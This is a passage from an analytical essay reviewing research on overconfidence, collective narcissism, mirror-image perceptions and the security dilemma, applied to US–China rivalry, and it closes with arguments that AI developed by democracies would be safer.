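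A subtler version of this problem can affect even well-calibrated governments in disputes between two countries. Suppose that when A puts its chance at 70 percent, it would win 70 percent of the time across all its disputes. A only has to fight when B refuses to back down, and B is more likely to refuse when its own evidence is favorable. In the earlier example, the two sides' combined evidence gave A a 61 percent chance and B a 39 percent chance, so A had overrated itself by 9 points and B by 21. Someone who studied only the disputes that ended in war could find overconfidence on both sides, even if neither side was overconfident across all its disputes.

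This weakens one of Johnson's arguments. In his RSIS commentary, he points out that overconfidence recurs across time and among both defenders and attackers, and infers that it must have a common, persistent cause. Selection is such a cause, and it can apply to defenders too, because they usually choose to resist instead of giving way.

Selection could also explain the shift from fear to confidence that *The Rubicon Theory of War* addresses. Most governments that think they would lose a war try to avoid fighting, so those that do go to war tend to be more confident than governments in peacetime. Johnson and Tierney's theory implies that the same leader becomes more confident as war approaches, whereas selection alone would leave each leader's confidence unchanged.

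### Whether rational rivals can both stay optimistic

If a state's willingness to fight is a sign that it has good evidence that it would win, a rational opponent should take that into account before going to war. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that mutual optimism therefore cannot lead rational states to war.

A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob reasons the same way, so he will play only with a 4 or higher, and Alice's 4 can't beat any of those. Both should therefore hold out for a 5. But if Bob will play only with a 5 or a 6, Alice's 5 can at best tie, so both should hold out for a 6. Then the only possible result is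 a tie, which isn't worth the fee, so nobody plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for governments that start from the same assumptions and differ only in their private information. If war requires both to stand firm, and both know that it is about to happen, at least one will prefer to settle. They describe this as having a "hot line" that one side will always want to use to make an offer that prevents the war. The result even holds for some leaders who ignore unpleasant information. It can fail if the governments start from different assumptions that no information explains, for example if each assumes that its own soldiers are braver. This result suggests that two governments that both still expect to gain from fighting just before a war are probably not fully rational, which supports Johnson's argument.

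Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that a crisis is not like a bet. Alice can decline to play and lose nothing, but a government can't stop a rival's attack by declining to fight. It has to offer the rival something at least as good as war. In Fey and Ramsay's model, either side can impose a settlement, even one its opponent thinks is worse than fighting. In Slantchev and Tarar's example, war is worth 0.25 to each side and the settlement gives one of them only 0.2. That country would rather fight, but in the model it can't.

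In the kind of model that Slantchev and Tarar prefer, war can start with a sensible gamble. Suppose that B will attack unless A offers it a better share of a prize. B has a 70 percent chance of winning if it is strong and a 40 percent chance if it is weak, and only B knows which it is. If war costs each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize, a strong B will accept no less than 0.6 and a weak B no less than 0.3. Suppose also that A thinks the two are equally likely. If A offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If A offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 if B is weak and fights a war worth 0.2 to it if B is strong, for an average of 0.45. A therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war half the time.

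Fey and Ramsay object that A is no longer optimistic once B refuses. A now knows that B is strong, and A would raise its offer if the model allowed it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that A may not learn this much from a refusal. If B could be weak, moderately strong or very strong, A might reasonably follow a refusal with another offer that a very strong B would reject. They also show that if A could always prevent an attack by continuing to talk, A would never have to concede anything.

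Slantchev and Tarar have the better model of a crisis, because governments can attack without their victims' consent. Fey and Ramsay later studied this case themselves in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019). They find that when either side can start a war, some risk of war exists whenever one side might be optimistic, and that wars can even break out between two pessimists. But this doesn't refute the dice game's lesson that a rival's willingness to fight is evidence about its strength, except to the extent that the rival might be bluffing.

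The same reasoning applies to American and Chinese leaders who each describe their own country's AI as the safer one. Each side has heard the other's opinion, and neither seems to have changed its mind. This may not be due to bias, since each can dismiss the other's statements as propaganda. It would be hard to explain without bias if both were sincere, had the same risk in mind and thought the other side equally good at judging it.

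### Telling the explanations apart

One test for bias is whether governments' estimates move closer together when they share information. Rational leaders' estimates should, as A's and B's did when they exchanged honest estimates. Vain leaders' estimates would move less, because each leader would assume that the other was self-deceived. Both sides must be able to check the information, as they could with the results of an inspection, since rational leaders ignore boasts too. Private information also can't explain confidence unrelated to ability, like that of the players in the 2006 wargame.

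Another test is whether leaders also overrate plans that they don't carry out. If they do, selection can't be the reason, because the unbiased government that considered 100 attacks underrated the 50 it rejected. But leaders who underrate rejected plans may still be biased. If vanity had added 10 points to all of that government's estimates, they would have been 80 or 40 percent, and it would still have underrated the attacks it rejected. The average of all 100 estimates is more informative, because it would be 50 percent, the true chance, for the unbiased government and 60 percent for the vain one.

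Nobody can check an estimate of who would have won a war that never happened, so researchers need questions whose answers can be checked whatever leaders decide. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials and finds them overwhelmingly overconfident. The strategist's curse can't easily explain that result, because the officials were judging how likely statements were to be true, not choosing which wars to fight. However, the officials' mistake was being too certain, which is different from overrating one's own country.

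## Collective narcissism and inflated pictures of one's own nation

Citizens can overrate their country's worth as well as its strength, and resent foreigners who don't share their opinion. Psychologists call this combination *collective narcissism*. In *Collective Narcissism*, Golec de Zavala, Dyduch-Hazar and Lantos (2019) define it as the belief that one's group is exceptional and entitled to privileged treatment, but not recognised enough by others. The claim to be exceptional can rest on almost anything, including military might, God's love, past suffering, or the group's own benevolence and trustworthiness.

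The idea of collective narcissism comes from Theodor Adorno and Erich Fromm, who used it to explain the appeal of fascism in Germany. They thought that people who felt powerless took comfort in belonging to a great nation. In *The Psychology of Collective Narcissism*, Golec de Zavala describes how she made the idea measurable by rewriting questionnaires on individual narcissism. For example, a complaint that people had never given the respondent enough recognition became "Not many people seem to fully understand the importance of my group". Respondents rate nine such statements, including "My group deserves special treatment" and "It really makes me angry when others criticize my group", from 1 (total disagreement) to 6. Another is that the world would be "a much better place" if the respondent's group had a major say in it, which comes close to the asymmetric AI belief.

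The scale does not test whether the grievance is justified. Polish collective narcissists tend to believe that Western countries conspired to deny Poland credit for the fall of communism. The conspiracy is far-fetched, but the complaint about credit has some basis, since the Solidarity movement won Poland's election five months before the Berlin Wall fell.

*In-group satisfaction* is pride in one's group that does not depend on recognition by others. Researchers measure it with statements such as "I'm glad to be Portuguese". Many people have both kinds of pride, and Golec de Zavala and colleagues report correlations between them from 0.24 in an American sample to 0.69 in a Polish one. Researchers therefore separate the two statistically. Among people who are equally satisfied with their nation, those higher in collective narcissism are more hostile to outsiders. Among people with equal levels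 of collective narcissism, those who are more satisfied are no more hostile, and in some studies they are less hostile.

*The Relationship between the Brexit Vote and Individual Predictors of Prejudice* warns that this kind of adjustment can make results hard to interpret, because few people have much of one kind of pride and none of the other. It is safer to conclude that being glad to belong to one's country does not make people hostile. The evidence that it makes them friendlier is weaker.

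### From insult to retaliation

Collective narcissists believe that their nation is great and that foreigners fail to recognise it. Golec de Zavala (2024), in *Authoritarians and "revolutionaries in reverse"*, argues that they often explain this lack of recognition by deciding that foreigners are jealous or hostile. They then see criticism as an attack and their own retaliation as self-defence. Feeling threatened also increases collective narcissism, so the process can reinforce itself.

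In one experiment, Americans read a made-up interview with a foreign exchange student. If the student had criticised Americans, collective narcissists were more inclined to be hostile towards everyone from the student's country. Another study looked at Mexicans' reactions in 2006 to the wall the United States was building along their shared border, which the United States said would protect it from terrorists. Mexican collective narcissists saw the wall as an insult and were more willing to support destructive action against American companies.

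In one study, Polish collective narcissists were more likely to describe Syrian refugees as aggressive and dangerous, and this perception statistically accounted for their greater readiness to reject the refugees. However, the correlation between collective narcissism and rejecting the refugees was only 0.08.

In another experiment, people watched their national team play an online ball-tossing game against another country's team. When their team got half the throws, collective narcissists tended to feel that it had been left out. When it got only 5 percent, they tended to deny that anything was wrong and estimated its share at about 12 percent. The theory predicts the first reaction, but the second doesn't fit the simple idea that collective narcissists exaggerate every slight. Golec de Zavala and colleagues suggest that an obvious humiliation is too painful to admit. That may be right,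 but a theory is hard to test if it allows people either to exaggerate an insult or to deny it.

### How strong the link is

Golec de Zavala and colleagues combined 38 studies with 14,592 participants and found a small average correlation (0.19) between collective narcissism and hostility to other groups. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of people with above-average collective narcissism would also be above average in hostility, compared with 44 percent of everyone else.

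The results varied much more than chance would explain, from about zero to almost 0.5. The average also covers only the groups that researchers expected collective narcissists to dislike. In Poland, collective narcissism was linked to prejudice against Jews but not to negative attitudes towards the French or British, whom Poles did not see as threatening. The average is therefore a better guide to how collective narcissists feel about a rival than to how they feel about foreigners in general.

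### Mistaking Poland for Russia

Most of this evidence is correlational, so collective narcissism might make people hostile, or living beside a hostile neighbour might make them collective narcissists. *A case of mistaken identity* (Guerra, Golec de Zavala and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,537 people in Portugal and Poland on what triggers collective narcissism.

Some participants watched a 90-second video of foreigners confusing the participants' country with a historic rival. The Portuguese saw Whitney Houston greet a Lisbon audience with "Hi Spain!", and the Poles saw Justin Bieber, on his way to a concert in Warsaw, say he was excited to visit Russia. Other participants watched a video on another subject, such as cycle lanes along the Polish-Russian border or the health benefits of turmeric. Everyone then filled in questionnaires, scored from 1 to 7, on collective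 narcissism, in-group satisfaction and hostility towards the rival.

| Participants | Rival | Collective narcissism after the mix-up video | Collective narcissism after other videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 Portuguese | Spain | 4.43 | 3.88 (turmeric) |
| 609 Portuguese | Spain | 4.08 | 3.88 (turmeric) |
| 332 Poles | Russia | 4.45 | 4.00 (cycle lanes), 4.01 (turmeric) |
| 455 Poles | Russia | 4.44 | 4.05 (cycle lanes), 4.25 (similarities between Poles and Russians) |

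Collective narcissism rose in all four experiments, while in-group satisfaction rose significantly in only one. In the pooled results, the correlation between seeing the mix-up and collective narcissism was 0.12. The link between collective narcissism and hostility, after adjustment for satisfaction, was 0.39. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about 0.05 for the video's effect on hostility through collective narcissism.

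The researchers assigned the videos at random, so the experiments are good evidence that the mix-up raised collective narcissism. They are also evidence that it slightly raised hostility, though that increase was not significant in the largest experiment. They don't show that the rise in collective narcissism caused the rise in hostility, because annoyance at the video could have raised both scores.

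Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a better control would show the same celebrity naming the country correctly. The hostility was also mild. In the first experiment it averaged 1.55 out of 7, so most of the Portuguese participants felt almost none towards Spaniards.

Poland and Portugal are smaller and historically weaker than the rivals in the videos. People in a great power may react differently, since foreigners rarely confuse the United States with China. But collective narcissism is also associated with other kinds of threat. In *An Intergroup Approach to Collective Narcissism*, Guerra, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues surveyed 936 people in Germany, Greece, Portugal and the United Kingdom about threats from other European countries to their power, resources or values. People who felt more threatened scored higher on both collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction,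 but only collective narcissism was associated with hostility once the researchers separated the two.

### China, America and military force

The surveys most relevant to a rivalry over AI come from Cai and Gries, whose results Golec de Zavala and colleagues include in their review. Collective narcissism correlated at 0.46 with negative attitudes on China policy among 279 Americans, and at 0.49 with negative attitudes on American policy among 436 Chinese people. In both countries, its correlation with prejudice against the other country's people was about 0.25. The similarity suggests that the same kind of national pride accompanies suspicion on both sides, though either side's suspicion might still be justified.

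People higher in collective narcissism also tend to be more supportive of military force. In another study in the review, collective narcissism had a correlation of 0.49 with support for the 2003 Iraq war among 263 Americans. A belief that other countries threatened the United States partly explained the link.

*Threat Perceptions from China in the West*, a master's thesis (Ludwig, 2024), surveyed 222 people in Germany and measured their collective narcissism about "the West". Those who scored higher tended to see more threat from China (a correlation of 0.58) and to be more supportive of military aggression against it (0.52). But average support for aggression was low, at 2.48 out of 7.

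The threat questions don't separate bias from accurate judgement. One was whether Chinese values on human rights differ from Western ones, and a well-informed person with no bias might say yes. Ludwig's questions about conspiracy theories are better evidence of error, because she and a chatbot had invented them. According to one theory, China was hiding a network of submarines under the harbours it was building abroad. People higher in collective narcissism found these theories more believable, with a correlation of 0.41.

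Ludwig also tested whether the press causes such fears by giving some participants a threatening news article about China and others a neutral one. Perceived threat was almost identical in the two groups (4.23 and 4.21), so her other results are only correlational. She proposes that threat leads to collective narcissism, then to conspiracy beliefs, and then to support for aggression, but other causal orders are possible.

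Hawkish views may also come from confidence in one's country's power, without any sense of grievance. *Hawks Become Us* draws on surveys in the United States, China and Russia, and on an experiment with Americans. It concludes that intuitively feeling that their own state is stronger makes people more hawkish, and that this feeling matters more than lasting differences between individuals. This conclusion is closer to Johnson's account of overconfidence. If it is right, collective narcissism may be a less important cause of hawkish policy than the correlations suggest.

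These surveys all sampled students or members of the public. They don't show that national leaders are collective narcissists, or that collectively narcissistic leaders make more aggressive decisions. One of the researchers told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that a major limitation of their studies was that they measured a trait of individuals and used it to explain conflict between groups.

Leaders' speeches can't fill this gap. Golec de Zavala and colleagues point out that politicians who simply want their country to dominate may complain about a lack of respect to win over collective narcissists. A president who does this may not share the grievance, but may still find it hard to ignore an insult from abroad once voters have taken the complaint seriously.

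### Claiming too much of history

Collective narcissism is an attitude, so a high score does not prove that someone is mistaken about their country. Questions about shares give better evidence of error, because the true shares cannot total more than 100 percent. In *We Made History*, Zaromb and colleagues (2018) asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what share of world history their own country had contributed, from 0 to 100 percent. The average answer ranged from 11 percent in Switzerland to 61 percent in Russia, with the United States at 30 percent. The 35 national averages totaled 1,156 percent. Even if no other country had contributed anything, the mean of those averages should have been below 3 percent, but it was 33 percent.

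Americans also overestimate how much their home states have contributed to the country's history. Putnam, Ross and colleagues asked 2,898 Americans what share of that history their state had contributed, and the answers ranged from 9 percent for Iowa to 41 percent for Virginia. The average was about 18 percent, but the true shares of 50 states can't average more than 2 percent.

Researchers have called these results collective or national narcissism, but nobody asked the students whether foreigners gave their country enough credit. The errors may not come from pride. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes a set of experiments in which people read about a made-up country called Oloram and guessed how much one of its territories, Adivigan, had contributed to its history. When Oloram had 50 territories, they guessed 12 percent on average,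 though the sensible guess was an equal share, 2 percent. They had no reason to be proud of a made-up territory, so most of the excess in Americans' claims for their home states could come from the way the question directs attention to one place.

Knowledge made the error worse. When Oloram had 20 territories, people who knew almost nothing about Adivigan gave it 14 percent, while people who had read detailed facts about its banks and trees gave it 36 percent. Most students know far more about their own country's history than about other countries', and that difference alone might explain how much they overclaim, without any vanity.

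The error disappeared when people had to consider the alternatives. People who rated only Adivigan, one of five territories, gave it 39 percent, but those who rated all five gave it 20 percent, the correct figure.

The same remedy only partly worked with real countries. For *Competing national memories of World War II*, Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019) surveyed people from eight countries on the Allied side. When people were asked only about their own country, their claims added up to 309 percent of the victory. When the same people had to divide 100 percent among all the Allies, the claims for their own countries still added up to 191 percent. Russians reduced their country's share from 75 to 64 percent, Americans from 54 to 37 and the British from 51 to 29.

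Thinking about the other Allies therefore removed more than half of the excess. Pride may explain some of the rest, but so may school lessons that concentrate on each country's own battles. The total doesn't show who was most mistaken. People from the other ten countries in the survey, which included three former Axis powers, gave the Soviet Union only 20 percent of the credit on average. Roediger and colleagues note that it carried much of the burden if deaths are a guide, so the Russians may have been closer to the truth than people in the other countries.

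People sometimes claim a large role for their country even when that role is unflattering. The shares of the Axis war effort that people in Germany, Italy and Japan claimed for their own countries added up to 140 percent, though few of them would regard their country's part in it as an achievement.

### Correcting an inflated image

In survey experiments in China, the political scientist Haifeng Huang found that many citizens overestimated how favourably people in other countries viewed China, as measured by polls of foreigners. When Huang told participants the poll results, they rated China and its political system less highly and expected less success for China abroad.

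This suggests that part of the inflated image came from a lack of information rather than private vanity. Chinese citizens see a great deal of state propaganda and have limited access to foreign news. Their willingness to revise their views also suggests that they were fairly rational but misinformed. Officials who see foreign polls and diplomatic reports may not share the mistake, but Huang's experiments did not test them.

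### Gloom about one's own country

People don't always flatter their nation. The psychologists Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar asked Americans to list things they were looking forward to and things they were worried about. People thought of more things to look forward to than to worry about in their own future, but the reverse was true for their country's future. If people extended their positive illusions about themselves to their nation, they should have been hopeful about both.

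Americans can also be harsh about one another. In *Narcissism and United States' Culture* by Miller, Maples and colleagues (2015), 100 American adults rated Americans in general as significantly more narcissistic than themselves or their acquaintances. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people admire their nation because they see it as an extension of themselves.

People can be pessimistic about their own country and still feel superior to a rival. They can expect their country to decline and blame foreigners for it, or think that its government is bad but the rival's is worse. In Moore and Healy's terms, these people are not overestimating their country, but they may be overplacing it. The belief that one's own country's AI would be safer than a rival's is also a comparison, so an American could worry about what American companies are building and still be convinced that China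 would do more harm with it.

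## Why a rival's actions look more threatening than one's own

The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner visited the Soviet Union and talked with people there in Russian. In 1961 he reported their view that America was the aggressor, that its government deceived its people and that nobody could trust it. Americans were saying the same things about the Soviet Union. Abbe (2026) recounts in *Perceiving a Competitor* that Bronfenbrenner found the Russians' distorted picture "curiously similar to our view of them" and called it a *mirror image*. Abbe, who writes for the US Army War College, sees the same pattern today, with the United States and China each describing the other's actions as expansionist, escalatory and exploitative of other countries.

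Bronfenbrenner relied on conversations with Soviet citizens, who had good reason to repeat the official line to a foreigner. Mirror-image beliefs also don't prove that both sides are wrong, since two governments can both be untrustworthy. But if each country says that it is arming only in self-defence and that the other is arming to attack, they can't both be right.

### Why peaceful intentions are hard to see

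When one state builds weapons or forms alliances to make itself safer, it often makes other states less safe, and they respond in kind. This is the *security dilemma*, and it can leave both sides more hostile and no safer. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) credits John Herz with coining the term in 1950 and lists the political scientist Robert Jervis among those who developed the idea.

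In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders make the security dilemma worse by assuming that everyone can see they are peaceful. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, said that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew the Americans were not aggressors. If Khrushchev knew this, he had no defensive reason to arm, so Soviet weapons could only be for attack. Kahneman and Renshon describe much the same mistake as the "illusion of transparency".

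Suppose officials think there is a 25 percent chance that a rival is planning aggression. They expect an aggressive rival to build up its forces 90 percent of the time, and a peaceful but frightened one to do so 60 percent of the time. If they then see a build-up, they should raise their estimate only to 33 percent, because frightened states arm too. But officials who are sure that the rival has nothing to fear from them might expect a peaceful rival to arm only 10 percent of the time. The same build-up would then raise their estimate to 75 percent, even though their only error is misjudging how their own country looks from abroad.

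Some mistrust would remain even without this mistake, because a government planning an attack would also say it was peaceful. Its rival therefore has little reason to believe such assurances, just as it has little reason to believe the boasts that Fearon discusses.

### The same act by two countries

In the 1960s the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American students how they felt about actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had taken. The students judged the same action more favourably when told that the United States had taken it.

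The students appear to have applied a double standard, though they may have been drawing on what they knew of the two governments. A matching experiment with Soviet students would have been more informative, because the two groups could not both have been right about whose actions were more defensive.

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked people on both sides of a conflict how much each side was motivated by love for its own group and how much by hatred of the other. The American participants, all Democrats or Republicans, rated either their own party or the opposing one. Representative samples of Israelis, and of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, rated the motives behind both sides' violence. In the table, higher numbers mean a stronger motive. The American ratings are not comparable with those in the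 other two rows.

| Who answered | Own side's love | Own side's hate | Other side's love | Other side's hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 American Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought their own side was motivated more by love than hate, and the other side more by hate than love, though Palestinians rated their own love and hate almost equally. Waytz and colleagues call this a bias, meaning a tendency to answer in a certain way, which need not be an error.

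One way to look for error is to compare each side's view of its enemy with the enemy's view of itself. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, close to Palestinians' own rating of 3.29, but they rated Palestinian love at only 2.23, while Palestinians rated it at 3.34. Palestinians also rated Israeli love lower than Israelis did, and they rated Israeli hatred at 3.45, compared with Israelis' own rating of 2.30. The American parties disagreed about love and hate by similar amounts. The one mistake all the groups may share is underestimating how much an enemy is trying to protect its own people. However, people also flatter themselves, so some of each gap could come from the self-descriptions.

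Believing that a rival acts out of hate may make conflicts harder to end. In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hate than to love tended to be less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23). The correlation is modest, and the influence could run the other way, because people who have given up on negotiations may come to see their enemies as hateful.

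In the last experiment, Waytz and colleagues offered some of 331 Democrats and Republicans money for judging the opposing party accurately. Those without the offer rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. The offer reversed this usual pattern, with hate rated at 4.35 and love at 4.70. Perhaps people know better than their first answers suggest and need a reason to think harder, or perhaps they guessed which answer the experimenters would pay for. If a lack of incentive were the whole problem, governments should rarely misread their rivals, because a mistake can lead to war. But individual officials may have different incentives, since overlooking a real threat can end a career more easily than exaggerating one.

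### The perceptual dilemma

Game theorists have often described the nuclear arms race as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each superpower is better off arming whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both arm than if both disarm. The psychologist Scott Plous doubted that leaders valued the outcomes this way. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he surveyed members of the US Senate and a group of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite to learn how each country valued four outcomes: both arm, both disarm, only the United States arms, or only the Soviet Union arms. He also reviewed public statements by American and Soviet politicians.

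Plous concluded that both sides liked mutual disarmament best, but each thought the other would most like to be the only one with weapons. He called this a *perceptual dilemma*. The table compares the two games using illustrative rankings, from 4 for a country's favourite outcome to 1 for its least favourite.

| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma: its real preference | Perceptual dilemma: its real preference | Perceptual dilemma: what its rival thinks it prefers |
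|---|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It arms, its rival disarms | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It disarms, its rival arms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if its rival disarms, a country gets 4 by arming and 3 by disarming. If its rival arms, it gets 2 by arming and 1 by disarming, so it arms either way. In the perceptual dilemma, a country whose rival disarms gets 4 by disarming and 3 by arming, so it would rather disarm if its rival did. But it thinks the rival will arm regardless, so it arms too. The rival reasons the same way, and each country sees the other's weapons as confirmation of what it already believed.

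The remedies differ because trust can solve only the perceptual dilemma. If we treat the numbers in the table as measures of value, a country in a perceptual dilemma should disarm once it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so it may be enough for one side to show that it means well. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a country that is certain its rival will disarm does better by arming, because arming is always worth 1 more. The countries therefore have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on inspections and on penalties that make cheating worth less than disarming.

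Plous (1987) tested this in the laboratory, with players in either a perceptual dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Some faced an opponent that matched their moves, and others faced one that cooperated unconditionally at first and then began matching. Matching alone kept both games competitive. Opening with cooperation led to significantly more cooperation among players in the perceptual dilemma than among those in the prisoner's dilemma. Because Plous set the payoffs, the experiment shows what might work in a perceptual dilemma, but not whether the arms race was one. A government that wrongly assumes it is in a perceptual dilemma and disarms alone gets its worst outcome.

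Plous's survey is valuable because he questioned people with real power, but it relies on what each side reported about its own preferences. A senator who says that the United States would rather disarm with the Soviet Union than be the only nuclear power is describing his own country's motives, so one would expect self-flattery. The stand-ins for the Soviet leaders may also have been more peaceable than the leaders themselves.

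Soviet conduct on biological weapons is a reason for caution about attributing fear of a rival to misperception. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the weapons in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them, as a government would if it most wanted to arm while its rival disarmed. However, Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If his superiors believed the same, even this case was partly a perceptual dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both disarm but thinks the other wants to arm alone.

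Some people outside the superpowers judged them less charitably than Plous did. Australian researchers asked members of the federal parliament, along with business, army and peace groups, how the United States and the Soviet Union valued the four outcomes. The respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma, and many thought both countries were aggressive. Australia was an American ally, so loyalty should have led them to think better of the United States. Perhaps they saw the superpowers' motives more clearly because they were not involved. But they may have inferred the motives from the weapons, which can't show which game the superpowers were in because both end up arming in either one.

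A race to build AI could be driven by a mistaken view of the rival or an accurate one. Amodei's call to slow AI development while holding China back makes sense for someone who would prefer mutual restraint but expects China to press ahead, whether or not China's leaders really would press ahead while the United States slowed down. A survey like Plous's could help tell these cases apart by asking American and Chinese officials what they would choose if they could verify the other side's restraint.

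### Taking the rival's point of view

Leaders may misread rivals because they don't see how their own country looks from abroad, but imagining the rival's point of view doesn't always help. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested its effects with parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people supported, often making them favour escalation. They conclude that it can backfire when people feel that the other side threatens their identity or goals.

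An American who imagines how Chinese officials view American naval patrols might decide that the officials are frightened and that fewer patrols would calm them. Another might decide that the officials are determined to drive the United States out of the region and that the United States needs more patrols. Neither has learned anything new about China. Kertzer and Renshon argue in a working paper, *Putting Things in Perspective*, that people start from their own beliefs and don't move far enough from them. In their three experiments, perspective-taking made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish.

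Other results are more favourable to perspective-taking. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyses data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States, finds that it made people less inclined to escalate, though little of that effect came from changes in how they saw the security dilemma. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* tested cooperation instead of confrontation. Nearly 5,000 Americans judged a proposed agreement on climate change or nuclear proliferation, some of them after considering the view of China's or India's leader, and the results were mixed. Perspective-taking might help in some disputes, but relying on it in a tense one would be risky.

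Abbe adds a cultural explanation that fits the evidence only in part. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain what people do by their character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. This suggests that Chinese observers should be quicker to see fear behind American weapons. Yet Kertzer and his co-authors found more security-dilemma thinking among Chinese respondents, and Abbe reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China. A general habit of considering circumstances apparently does little to prevent distrust of a particular rival. Chinese respondents may also have more to worry about, since American forces operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese forces operate near America's.

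Abbe recommends that officials learn how a rival thinks by studying its language, studying abroad and testing their assumptions, because imagining its view is not enough. This seems right, since Chinese citizens in Huang's experiments corrected their inflated idea of their country's image when they saw foreign polls.

### When the rival really is hostile

Some rivals are as bad as they look, so treating every fear as a misperception would be dangerous. In *Fear Factor* (2024), the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength and a show of resolve, but the same measures may frighten an insecure state into arming further. Leaders who can't tell which kind of rival they face risk provoking an insecure one or encouraging a greedy one, as Chamberlain encouraged Hitler.

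Democratic governments have sometimes been too trusting as well as too suspicious. In a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Baroch (1982) dismissed American hopes for the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s as unrealistic. Baroch called the report *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, which reversed the point of Bronfenbrenner's phrase, and used it to warn against assuming that a rival is like oneself.

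A rival's form of government might help show which kind of state it is. *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks 2025) reviews and defends survey experiments in which people read about an imaginary country that was about to develop nuclear weapons. Researchers chose at random whether to describe it as a democracy. American and British participants were significantly less willing to attack the democracy, and the description affected how threatening they found the country and whether they thought an attack would be moral. Later experiments in many countries found the same reluctance.

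As in Oskamp's experiment, a label changed how people judged the same conduct, but this label carries relevant information. Democracies have rarely, if ever, gone to war with each other, though they do fight non-democracies. A citizen of a democracy therefore has some reason to worry less about another democracy's weapons. The record is weaker evidence that a non-democratic rival wants war, because the democracy may have started the fighting.

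The label "democracy" might also call up a racial prejudice. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, in *Separate But Unequal*, argue that Americans who read the word picture a mostly white country, and that this is largely why they are reluctant to attack it. Tomz and Weeks reply that race can explain the result only if describing a country as a democracy both makes people think its population is white and, by doing so, makes them less willing to attack.

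Tomz and Weeks find little support for either. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had asked participants to write down what they thought the imaginary country was like. Tomz and Weeks had two people code the answers without knowing which description each participant had read, and the coders found no mention of skin colour in hundreds of entries. Fewer than one participant in twenty used even a word such as "Iranian" or "Western". In Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy's own experiments, people were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one, and they were still reluctant to attack democracies when they knew the country's racial make-up. On this evidence, racial prejudice doesn't explain the effect of regime type, though people may hold other mistaken ideas about autocracies.

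Kai Quek and Mark Bell found the same reluctance to attack democracies among the Chinese public (*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, 2018). This counts against the idea that people are just loyal to countries governed like their own, but doesn't rule it out, because the Chinese government calls its system a kind of democracy and some participants may have agreed.

National pride does not fully explain suspicion of a rival. Carnegie Endowment (2015) surveyed the public and elites in the United States and China and found that Americans and Chinese saw the two countries' basic characteristics very differently. But people who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily disparage the other. Cai and Gries found stronger correlations with collective narcissism, which combines national pride with a sense of grievance.

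A person's suspicion of a rival can be partly reasonable and partly biased. In the earlier example, officials thought there was a 25 percent chance that their rival was planning aggression. Suppose they learn that the rival is a dictatorship with a record of attacking its neighbours, and sensibly raise their estimate to 50 percent. A military build-up should then raise it to 60 percent. If they also assume that the rival has nothing to fear from their own country, the same build-up raises it to 90 percent. The rival's record and the build-up justify an estimate of 60 percent, and the other 30 points come from the officials' assumption that their own good intentions are obvious.

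## The case that AI built by democracies would be safer

In June 2026 American officials cast the United States as a "superhero" and China as a "supervillain" in the AI race, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*. A more careful version of this view holds that any government with very powerful AI will be tempted to abuse it, and that institutions such as elections, courts and a free press make abuse harder. Anthropic bases its *2028* paper on this idea, and writes that it respects the Chinese people and worries about any powerful authoritarian system with access to advanced AI.

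Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he trusts systems that can correct their mistakes, as democracies can. A dictator with an obedient robot army and total surveillance might never lose power. Suppose a democracy and a dictatorship each have a one-in-ten chance per decade of getting a cruel leader. If voters remove such leaders after five years, the democracy will have one about 5 percent of the time. If nobody can remove a cruel dictator, the dictatorship has a 65 percent chance of having one after a century.

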